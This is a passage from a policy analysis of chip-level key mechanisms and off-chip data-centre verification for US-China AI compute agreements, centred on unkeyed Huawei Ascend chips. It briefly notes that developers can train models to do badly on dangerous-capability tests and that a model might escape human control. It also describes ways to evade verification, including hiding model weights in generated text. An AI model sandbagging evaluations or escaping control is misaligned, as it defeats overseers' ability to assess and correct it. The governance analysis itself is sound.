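A shared key regime would control certain chips, but most of the agreements it might enforce cover what a country does with all of its chips. If the regime left out Chinese-made chips, China could obey every rule on its imported chips and still use its domestic ones to do what the agreement forbids.

### Moving restricted work to unkeyed chips

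Suppose the two governments agree on a cap for training runs, and a Chinese developer with 100,000 keyed Nvidia chips and 100,000 Ascends wants to exceed it. The developer moves its chatbot and other everyday services to the Nvidia chips and trains the new model on the Ascends. Reports from the Nvidia chips accurately show that they are only running finished models. American officials check the signatures and find nothing wrong, because the breach took place on the Ascends, which send no reports.

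This doesn't require stealing a key, opening a chip or faking a report, so better security in the keyed chips would not prevent it. The keyed chips even make it easier, because they do work that would otherwise occupy the Ascends.

Aarne and Petrie, who support flexHEGs, treat ungoverned chips as a separate problem from tampering. They write that a state could attack a flexHEG agreement by breaking into governed chips, or by gathering a large stock of chips without the mechanism, either by making them secretly or by stockpiling legal ones. They say ungoverned chips do not matter if the goal is only to stop particular actors from doing dangerous work on particular machines, but they concede that few policy goals are that narrow.

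They propose that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that chips without the mechanism cannot disappear into secret clusters. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations. For China, the register would have to include Huawei's factories and the data centres that buy their chips, and a regime limited to American-designed chips would give Washington no access to either.

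Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starting from their goal rather than from the hardware. They want governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, and argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A regime that held back American developers while Chinese ones trained on Ascend chips would be close to such a pause.

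### An unequal bargain

The regime would also bind the two countries unequally. American developers rely almost entirely on American-designed chips, so once keyed chips had replaced the older ones, the rules would cover nearly all of America's AI computing power. In China, the rules would cover only imported keyed chips.

How much this matters depends on what the keys control. If keyed chips only report on their use, the United States gives up information about most of its computing power and learns about part of China's. If the keys cap use, American developers physically cannot exceed the limit on their keyed chips, while only a promise restrains the use of Ascend chips.

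Operating licences that need both signatures are the worst case for Washington. By refusing to sign, Beijing could shut down nearly all American AI chips, but Washington could shut down only the chips China imports. It is hard to imagine an American government accepting that. A licence that needs only one signature would remove the danger, but also most of the reason for having joint licences.

The imbalance is smaller in computing power than in units, but it will probably grow. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping its H200 to China, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. Each Ascend that replaces an Nvidia chip adds to the number of chips outside the regime.

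### Whether China's output is too small to matter

One reply is that China makes too few chips for their exclusion to matter, since Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of computing power to escape any register, but doubt that this would stop an agreement from governing the most powerful models.

But the relevant figure for a cap is how many operations China's own chips could put into one training run, not how their output compares with Nvidia's total. Nvidia's chips serve the whole world, and a single run uses only a small fraction of them. The following calculation is illustrative rather than a published estimate, and only its first number comes from Epoch AI.

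880,000 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations

The first number is Huawei's estimated output for 2026 in H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. The 0.3 is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. The 7.8 million seconds is 90 days.

As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips Huawei makes in one year could do four times as many operations in three months. American developers have probably trained larger models since then, so this does not mean that China could match the leading developers of late 2026. Still, Huawei's output is a lot of computing power for one model, even though it is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

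Much of that output depends on foreign memory that Huawei is using up. If each Ascend 950DT equals half an H100, the roughly 240,000 with Chinese HBM could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time, a little over half of the 2025 record.

Both results are upper limits, because they are based on every chip working on the same model. Many companies own these chips, and a year's production is not complete until the end of the year. A government could order the owners to pool their chips, but training one model across distant sites is difficult, and such a large transfer of chips would be hard to hide.

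However, some individual owners are becoming large enough to matter. DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about eight months at 30% utilisation. The calculation also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the Ascends Huawei produced in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 800,000.

Even without Huawei's 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training, the remaining chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The 950PRs make up half of Huawei's chips in 2026 but provide only about 43% of the computing power.

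The same chips are also needed to run finished models. Matching the 2025 record in 90 days would take about a quarter of Huawei's annual output and leave many customers waiting. A government might accept that for a project it considered vital.

### Large models trained on Chinese chips

This arithmetic matters only if large training runs on Chinese chips succeed, and DeepSeek's R2 run failed. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at running models but struggling with the far more complex task of training them.

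Several developers have nevertheless reported successful runs since the R2 failure. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a fragment of the text it learns from). Two of the six process the token and four work out how to correct the parameter. Most recent large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. The totals below use this rule to estimate each run's size and were not reported by the developers.

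In January 2026 the state-owned carrier China Telecom released TeleChat3, trained entirely on Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips. The largest version has 105 billion parameters, 4.7 billion of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). That works out to about 4 × 10²³ training operations, less than a thousandth of the 2025 record. China Telecom gave no figures for efficiency or failure rates.

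In June, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek's flagship (Shen 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Meituan said it had trained and run the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips (The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). About 48 billion parameters are active on average. Reports put the training data at more than 30 or more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10²⁵ operations. This is more than 20 times as many as TeleChat3 took, but a fiftieth of the 2025 record.

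Meituan did not name the chipmaker. 杨 (2026) mentions in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the team worked on HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, so the chips were probably Ascends. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reported that the model was not yet on the usual download site, which made independent checks difficult. Outsiders who downloaded the model could test how good it is, but they could not tell from it which chips were used in training.

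China Telecom's next model is better documented. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pretraining a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. If the lab used as many tokens as Meituan, it needed about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The lab says it is now training models with a trillion parameters.

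The lab had to design the model around the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at other arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. The lab therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. It also found that small delays matter more in large clusters. When it stopped other tasks from competing for the host computers' processors, training sped up by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. A developer could not simply move a run designed for Nvidia chips to Ascends at short notice, although published methods like these make the move easier to prepare for.

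Many Chinese teams adapt models to run on Chinese chips, but very few have so far trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on those chips from start to finish, as 云 (2026) reported in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*.

Alibaba may be next. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its own T-Head unit, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). VietTimes reports that Alibaba expects most of its future models to rely entirely on Chinese chips. In Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, Wu says Chinese computing power is developing faster than the company expected. He was speaking to investors about an unfinished model and chips that Alibaba rents out, so the finished model will be better evidence than the announcement.

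The reports also give some idea of whether 30% utilisation is realistic. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports 34% on Ascend 910Cs for DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. The team started at 12% with openly available software and found that communication between chips took up more than half of their working time. But this was post-training, which adapts an already pretrained model and usually takes far less computing power than pretraining. What appears to be the same project used about 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

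LongCat-2.0 suggests that utilisation is lower in a large cluster. 杨 reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. By the six-operations rule, that is about 67 trillion operations a second for each of the 50,000 chips, or 8% of peak speed if they were 910Cs. The true figure could be higher, because Meituan may have used weaker chips or only part of the cluster, and the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic. At 8%, all of Huawei's 2026 output would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, just above the 2025 record. To reach that scale in three months, China would need either much better software than Meituan seems to have had or nearly all of Huawei's chips in one project.

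### Which goals fail

The number of chips needed to break a cap on training runs depends heavily on the cap's level. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The table gives the estimated number of H100-equivalents needed to complete runs of different sizes in 90 days, with that number as a share of Huawei's 2026 output in brackets.

| Size of run in operations | At 30% utilisation | At 8% utilisation |
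|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed ban) | 430 (0.05%) | 1,600 (0.2%) |
| 10²⁵ (about LongCat-2.0) | 4,300 (0.5%) | 16,000 (2%) |
| 10²⁶ | 43,000 (5%) | 160,000 (18%) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (largest estimate as of September 2025) | 210,000 (24%) | 800,000 (91%) |

Keys in American-designed chips alone could not enforce a cap of 10²⁴. LongCat-2.0 exceeded it about tenfold, and a few thousand Ascends could break it even at 8% utilisation. Breaking a cap of 10²⁶ would take one of the largest clusters in China.

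A training run large enough to break a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would be out of reach for now, since it would take about 4.3 million H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation, nearly five times Huawei's output in 2026. But that cap would also allow runs 20 times as large as the 2025 record. A stricter cap would take fewer chips to break, so it would depend more on including Chinese chips.

Even fewer chips are needed to break rules on adapting and using finished models. Aarne and Petrie note that a violator needs many compromised chips to break rules on developing models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. Unkeyed chips allow the same violations without tampering. If about 1,000 Ascends can retrain one of China's largest models, keys in Nvidia chips cannot enforce, for example, a ban on removing a model's safeguards.

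A regime without Chinese chips might still serve narrower goals. The United States could learn whether exported Nvidia chips are still at an agreed site and what their owners do with them, even if there were Ascend chips elsewhere. Keyed chips could also help verify a promise about a particular data centre, if inspectors could confirm that it contained no unkeyed chips. Even a cap might delay a country that relied on keyed chips, because it would need time to replace them.

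## The case that a regime limited to American-designed chips is still useful

American companies design the chips that provide almost all of the AI computing power produced each year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000, which would give Nvidia about 96% of their combined total. A regime limited to American-designed chips could therefore govern most new AI computing power without Huawei's cooperation.

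That share matters most if the aim is to govern the most capable models rather than every large one. Aarne and Petrie expect the developers with the most computing power to continue to have the most capable models, because better algorithms help them too. These developers can then use their models to defend against threats from weaker ones. On this view, an agreement only has to cover the most capable models at any given time, and it is tolerable if a Chinese model trained on Ascend chips is some way behind them. The argument is much weaker for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. For example, if any model above a certain level might escape human control, a stronger American model may offer little protection.

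### What the 96% leaves out

The figure compares only two companies. Including the other Chinese designers lowers Nvidia's share to about 95%. Including Google, Amazon and AMD would raise the American share but lower Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and its own TPU chips provide around three quarters of that. A regime that signed up only Nvidia would therefore miss Google's TPUs, which make up nearly a fifth of the total.

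The 96% also covers only new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of chips already sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, all of it unkeyed. If keyed chips were on sale today, the old chips would quickly lose importance, because Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds that total. But if keyed chips first went on sale at the start of 2029, the unkeyed stock would by then be well over 130 million H100-equivalents. That counts the 15 million, Nvidia's 2026 output and the nearly 100 million expected from Nvidia in 2028, but leaves out 2027. At Nvidia's 2028 rate, keyed chips would take more than a year to match the unkeyed stock.

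A share of world production also does not show which chips are in Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Nvidia could write jointly signed firmware for smuggled chips, but owners who hide their chips are unlikely to install it.

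### Who gains from partial coverage

China would gain a check on American computing power whether or not Ascend chips carried keys. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Beijing could learn a great deal from the reports of a few owners. But if Google kept its TPUs out of the regime, those reports would omit about a quarter of the five companies' computing power.

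The United States would gain a check on China only to the extent that China used keyed chips. Epoch AI expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. If they could buy keyed Nvidia chips freely, they might use them for their most demanding work. But Tom's Hardware reports pressure on Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of the country's demand, which would leave little room for imports.

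Covering half of the computing power China adds in 2026 would take less than 5% of Nvidia's output. Chinese makers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year, so China would have to import the same amount in keyed chips. Covering 80% would take 4.4 million, or about 19% of Nvidia's output. But the 1.1 million Chinese-made H100-equivalents would remain unkeyed, and in theory they are enough for a training run larger than the 2025 record.

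Washington might well reject such an imbalance. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts this exchange and calls the problem the assurance dilemma, in which neither side will hold back unless it can confirm that the other is doing the same. Keys in American-designed chips would give that confirmation to Beijing but not to Washington.

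The United States might have its own reasons to let China check its AI work. Aarne and Petrie worry that a country falling behind in AI might attack while it still has the military strength to do so. The leading country could try to prevent this with what they call a sovereignty guarantee, a verifiable promise that its AI work will not undermine the other's nuclear deterrent. If the United States made this promise, only American computing power would need to be open to checking. But proving that it was keeping the promise would be extremely hard, because AI might lead to unforeseen weapons, and ruling them out could mean monitoring the country's entire research system.

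How much risk would justify a one-sided deal? Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two rivals who can keep an agreement or race for dominance. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement wins an uninterrupted race, breaking it does not pay as long as

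*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10%, a country should keep the agreement unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would carry a higher risk than that.

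The same formula applies to the decision to join. A leading country with an 80% chance of winning should join if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. An agreement that leaves Chinese chips unrestricted is worth less to the United States. If the agreement's value falls from 1 to 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk has to exceed 33%. The model probably makes agreements look too attractive, since it treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. They suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions to bring the leader in. Without concessions, an American government would have to be very worried about AI to accept binding limits that didn't cover Ascend chips.

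### Bargains that avoid the imbalance

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between targeted deployment of flexHEGs, which covers only chips of particular concern, and comprehensive deployment, which covers all new AI chips in data centres. A regime limited to American-designed chips would eventually be close to comprehensive in the United States but only targeted in China. They think enforcing safety rules through targeted deployment adds little to reporting, because an owner willing to break a rule openly can move the work to other chips. Narrower agreements therefore tend to rely on reporting.

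One option is to put keys only on exported chips. American data centres would stay outside the regime, so Washington would give up nothing at home. Reports of a chip's location could reveal illegal resale, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse discuss, would require location reporting on advanced American chips. With joint signing, Washington could not add a shut-off after the sale, a protection China would not get from a purely American mechanism. But China would learn nothing about American computing power, so the bargain would be closer to a trade deal than to arms control.

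The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales to China. Since January 2026, its export-control agency has reviewed sales of certain chips case by case and set six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments, according to Forkast. The outlet says these rules have made it commercially untenable to sell Nvidia's most advanced products in China. Adding keys to the conditions would achieve nothing if nobody bought the chips.

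The two governments could instead name an equal number of data centres and fit them with keyed chips. Developers there could report how much computing power each training run used and which safety tests the model passed. If the reports accounted for nearly all significant work at a site, outsiders could conclude that no large secret run had taken place there. They could also check each model that companies released against the reported runs. A model with no match must have been trained elsewhere, perhaps on a cluster of Ascends. Aarne and Petrie think companies are unlikely to spend enormous sums on models they cannot release, but a government might do so for its own use.

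An even smaller version would use keyed chips only to test finished models. A Chinese developer could train a model on Ascends, load it onto a few keyed chips and run agreed tests for dangerous abilities. The chips would sign the results without revealing the model to the Americans or the test questions to the developer. This needs far fewer keyed chips than monitoring whole training runs, and it works no matter which chips trained the model. The tests are the weak point, because developers can train a model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

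A regime that covers only American-designed chips is probably best suited to enforcing rules against misuse by third parties. Neither government wants terrorists to use advanced AI, and Huawei sells so few chips abroad that American designs dominate the market in most other countries. Keyed chips could stop working when they leave an approved location, or block large training runs that lack a permit. However, they cannot detect whether a user searching for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them. Foreigners can also rent Huawei's Ascend chips in China, so Beijing would have to screen those customers itself.

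Aarne and Petrie see another use for targeted enforcement. Keyed chips could block the transfer of a powerful model's weights, the numbers it has learned, to any unapproved device. If the protection held, thieves could not run an American model on Ascends, even if China had no keyed chips. The protection would not help with models whose developers publish the weights, as many Chinese developers do.

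Washington could instead make American coverage depend on Chinese coverage. American chips could leave the factory with both public keys but respond only to the American signature until keyed chips made up an agreed share of China's computing power. Or Washington could bind particular data centres for three months at a time and renew only if Beijing did the same. Aarne and Petrie mention such time-limited commitments, though not as a way to match coverage.

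To match coverage, both sides would have to agree on how many chips China has. If China added 1 million H100-equivalents of keyed chips to the estimated 2 million it already has, a third of its computing power would be under the regime. But uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips alone means that share could be anywhere from 25% to 38%. China would want a low estimate of its unkeyed chips and the United States a high one, because a lower estimate would bring more American chips under the regime.

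### A veto for each side

Aarne and Petrie also describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc could withhold operating licences from much of the other's computing power. The veto is meant to give a country that is falling behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect governments to use it regularly. They compare it to mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Refusing a licence would be a much less violent way to stop a rival than attacking its data centres.

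If only American-designed chips had keys, the veto would be as lopsided as under any other licence that needs both countries' signatures. The two sides could address this by placing equal amounts of computing power under licence. If each committed 1 million H100-equivalents, China would be risking half of its estimated stock at the end of 2025, while the United States would be risking less than 5% of Nvidia's output for 2026. Beijing would probably ask instead that each side commit an equal share of its computing power. Either way, China would first need 1 million H100-equivalents of keyed chips to commit.

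A narrower veto could apply only to training runs that go beyond existing models. Everyday services would keep running during a dispute, which would make the threat less drastic and perhaps easier to accept. But Aarne and Petrie consider this veto harder to build than a plain licence, since the chips would have to detect which runs it covers. The veto would also leave Chinese developers free to attempt such runs on Ascend chips.

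### How quickly China could leave

A country that makes its own chips can leave any regime by producing unkeyed ones. Aarne and Petrie are somewhat reassured that this would be gradual, because the other parties would have time to react. For China to leave a regime that included Ascends, Huawei would have to resume making them without the mechanism. If the regime excluded Ascends, China could leave just by moving work off its imported chips.

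Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month. At 30% utilisation, a 90-day training run as large as the 2025 record would need about 210,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long Huawei would take to make that many at a steady rate, starting from none.

| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents a month | Time to make 210,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 | 10,000 | 21 months |
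| All chips, 2026 | 73,000 | 3 months |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 2028 | 83,000 | 2.5 months |
| 5 million Ascend 910Cs a year, if HBM were no limit | 330,000 | 19 days |
| Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030 | 1 to 1.5 million | 4 to 6 days |

The warning time is inversely proportional to chip output, so doubling production halves it. The training run would add three months. At 8% utilisation, the times in the table would be almost four times as long. By 2030 the largest runs will probably need far more chips than in 2025, which would lengthen the warning if a country were trying to match those runs, but not if it were trying to exceed a fixed cap.

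China could also prepare to shorten the warning. Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do, so a government that planned to leave the regime could stockpile memory and then finish many chips in a burst. SMIC's eight-month production time might not give outsiders more warning either. If keyed and unkeyed Ascends differed only in the public key the factory burns into them, Huawei could switch from one to the other at the end of production.

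Existing chips are a bigger problem for the argument. China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Huawei would make in two years at its 2026 rate, and none of them are keyed. If Beijing could pool even a tenth of them, it would hardly need to wait for new production. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of old chips based on makers' records, followed by registration and some retrofits. The census would be least reliable for smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason to keep them out of the records.

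The argument that China could leave the regime only slowly is more persuasive about the overall balance of computing power than about dangerous models. At 73,000 H100-equivalents a month, Huawei would need about 31 months to make a tenth of what Nvidia makes in 2026, but that doesn't show how soon China could build a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits by a country's breakout time, the time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that AI has no comparable measure, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the computing power used to train it.

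A warning is useful only if the United States can act on it. If keyed chips only send reports, American developers can start larger runs as soon as Washington decides that China has left the regime. Aarne and Petrie think this makes reporting agreements more stable, because a defector gains little before the other side responds. But they also fear that a sudden collapse could set off a very fast and dangerous race.

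If the keys enforce a cap, the United States needs China's signature to lift it from its own chips, and China would have little reason to sign if it had just left the regime. Washington could instead have Nvidia make unkeyed chips. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia would produce about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month, more than Huawei makes in two years. That prospect might discourage Beijing from leaving. But Beijing would also see that its own check on American computing power could become worthless within months if Washington left first.

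## The case for checking data centres instead of relying on keys inside chips

Huawei's Ascend chips need electricity, cooling and network cables just as Nvidia's do, and inspectors can check all of these without Huawei's signing key. Supporters of off-chip verification therefore want an agreement to cover data centres, whoever made the chips inside them. Inspectors, network taps and sensors would show what a site was doing, so nobody would have to trust the chips' firmware.

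*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps on the links between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. For now, they expect that cheats could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip methods, and they list many research problems still to be solved.

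### Checking a cluster of Ascends

Suppose both governments accept a cap on training runs, and a Chinese company has a data centre with 50,000 Ascend chips. American officials would check it roughly as follows, and Chinese officials would check American data centres the same way.

1. The company declares the site, with the model, number and serial numbers of its chips. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras and seals, which show whether anyone moves them later.
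2. Inspectors make sure that every cable leaving the building passes through a recording device. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Americans, while the company keeps the data.
3. The company reports which models it trained or ran, on which chips and for how long.
4. The Americans pick some of these records at random. The company sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides trust, and a matching hash proves that nobody has altered it.
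5. The neutral data centre repeats the computation and compares the results. The Americans learn only whether they match.
6. The Americans add up the confirmed work and compare it with what 50,000 Ascends could have done in that time. If too little is left over for a forbidden run, the company has kept to the cap.

Officials need to check relatively few records. If a share *p* of the records is false and officials sample *k* records, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. As Cankaya (2026) points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, this chance doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. With 3,200 samples, officials have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand.

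But sampling only catches false records. If the company leaves a secret run out of its records, officials have to notice that some of the chips' time is unaccounted for, which is harder. The Shenzhen team that retrained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascends nearly tripled utilisation, largely by speeding up communication between chips. A dishonest operator with the faster software could claim to use the slower version, finish the declared job in about a third of the time, and use the rest for something else. Repeating the job might not expose this, because faster communication need not change the results. Power meters might, but Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best possible utilisation, and the power it would draw at that level, as an unsolved problem.

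*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recent design for the recording device, and the design does not need a processor that both governments trust. The device has to stop the company from hiding messages in its traffic, and stop the Americans from learning anything except hashes. It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing cannot carry a message. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it.

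So far the device exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues argue that existing network equipment already does similar work at full speed, and that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### How on-chip and off-chip methods compare

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study for the University of Oxford. They are sceptical of adding new mechanisms to AI chips. Doing so might need the active help of Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Each side would also want proof that the other had hidden nothing in the design, but nobody can examine the whole structure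 of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Off-chip devices can be simpler than keys inside chips. Harack and colleagues note that older factories could make them, perhaps with both countries taking part, and that designing, producing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused effort.

Their scheme combines such devices with a neutral data centre that both governments inspect and secure. They describe another version that uses confidential computing, a feature of some chips that protects data during processing and lets the chip attest to the code it runs. That version suits Nvidia better than Huawei. Ansari considers the H100's confidential computing the most relevant for AI governance today, though not yet ready for governments to rely on. The network version is the more natural choice for Ascends because it requires much less of the chip.

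Harack and colleagues think rules for data centres cannot be verified today but could be within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. They say many questions remain about the cost, difficulty and time of installing the network version at scale, and they call for a realistic plan for the neutral data centre. The scheme also cannot, by itself, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious limitation because AI agents now do so much of their work online, although it matters less for a cap on training.

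Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare ways to verify an agreement. To confirm where chips are, inspectors could start counting them immediately. A chip could instead prove its rough location by replying to signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away it can be. This avoids an inspection, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location. To confirm that a site isn't training a large model, they consider rerunning part of its computation promising in principle, but call the neutral data centre this requires "a tall order". They conclude that physical access can often make up for immature technology, and that most of the methods they reviewed still need years of development.

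### A draft agreement that counts chips from any maker

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts this approach into legal rules, defining chips by what they can do. To score a chip, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. An Ascend 950 scores about 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 with 8-bit numbers and about 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as about half an H100 whichever speed Huawei advertises.

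Any linked group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 32 Ascend 950s, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The draft names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example, along with systems from Nvidia and Google. By Epoch AI's conversion, one CloudMatrix provides roughly 300 H100-equivalents, almost 20 times the limit.

Each country would have 120 days to gather its chips into declared sites and submit a register of them, including how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction. These rules would apply to chips already in use, so the agreement would cover the unkeyed stock that a shared key regime leaves out. The draft also provides for monitoring chip factories.

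The proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the monitoring of those above 10²², would apply to Ascend and Nvidia chips alike. The limit is lower, at 10²³, for further training of models that predate the agreement. A monitored run could begin only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. Each government could therefore veto the run, as it could with jointly signed permits, but without any change to the chip.

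Officials could check a site in many ways, including using cameras, measuring power and re-running declared work. If none of these gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The agreement's goal of halting progress towards superintelligence is also much more ambitious than the goals of most arms-control proposals. But counting chips and monitoring sites would work just as well with a higher cap.

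### Adding devices to existing Ascend systems

An operator could retrofit Ascend systems with cable taps, power sensors, or sealed boxes like a flexHEG's. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A recording device at the edge of the building needs the least from Huawei because it handles ordinary internet traffic and never touches the links between Ascend chips. But it cannot record what the chips send to each other, so a company could train a secret model inside the building and get it out through gaps in the device's monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the largest gap is the text that AI models produce, because small variations in wording can carry a hidden message. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to extract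 a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Taps between the chips would give a much better view, but they would have to fit Huawei's connectors, keep up with its links and interpret the format Ascends use to exchange data. Unless Huawei provided the specifications, engineers would have to work out the format from captured traffic. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions of network taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which for an Ascend would mean changing Huawei's boards.

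The size of Huawei's systems adds to the work of monitoring them, because any link without a tap could carry undeclared traffic. The taps must also add very little delay, since small interruptions waste more time in larger clusters.

Another option is to limit traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry the text of questions and answers, but not the constant stream of corrections that chips exchange when they train a model together. The table gives rough estimates of how long groups of different sizes would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

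| Linked Ascend 950s | At 30% utilisation | At 8% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20 months | 6 years |
| 8,192 (Huawei's next system) | 9 days | 5 weeks |
| 160,000 (DeepSeek's planned cluster) | 12 hours | 2 days |

Limiting the traffic between Huawei's 8,192-chip systems would do little to enforce a ban at 10²⁴, because a single system could exceed that limit in days. Officials would have to slow the links inside each system, which would remove much of what makes Huawei's design competitive. With a cap of 10²⁶, they could leave those links at full speed, because one system alone would need at least two and a half years to reach the cap.

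### Re-running work from Ascends

Repeating a computation to check it is harder when the two chips have different designs, because they can give slightly different answers to the same sum. Chips round after each step, and different designs may add the numbers in a different order. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds each 0.4 separately, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

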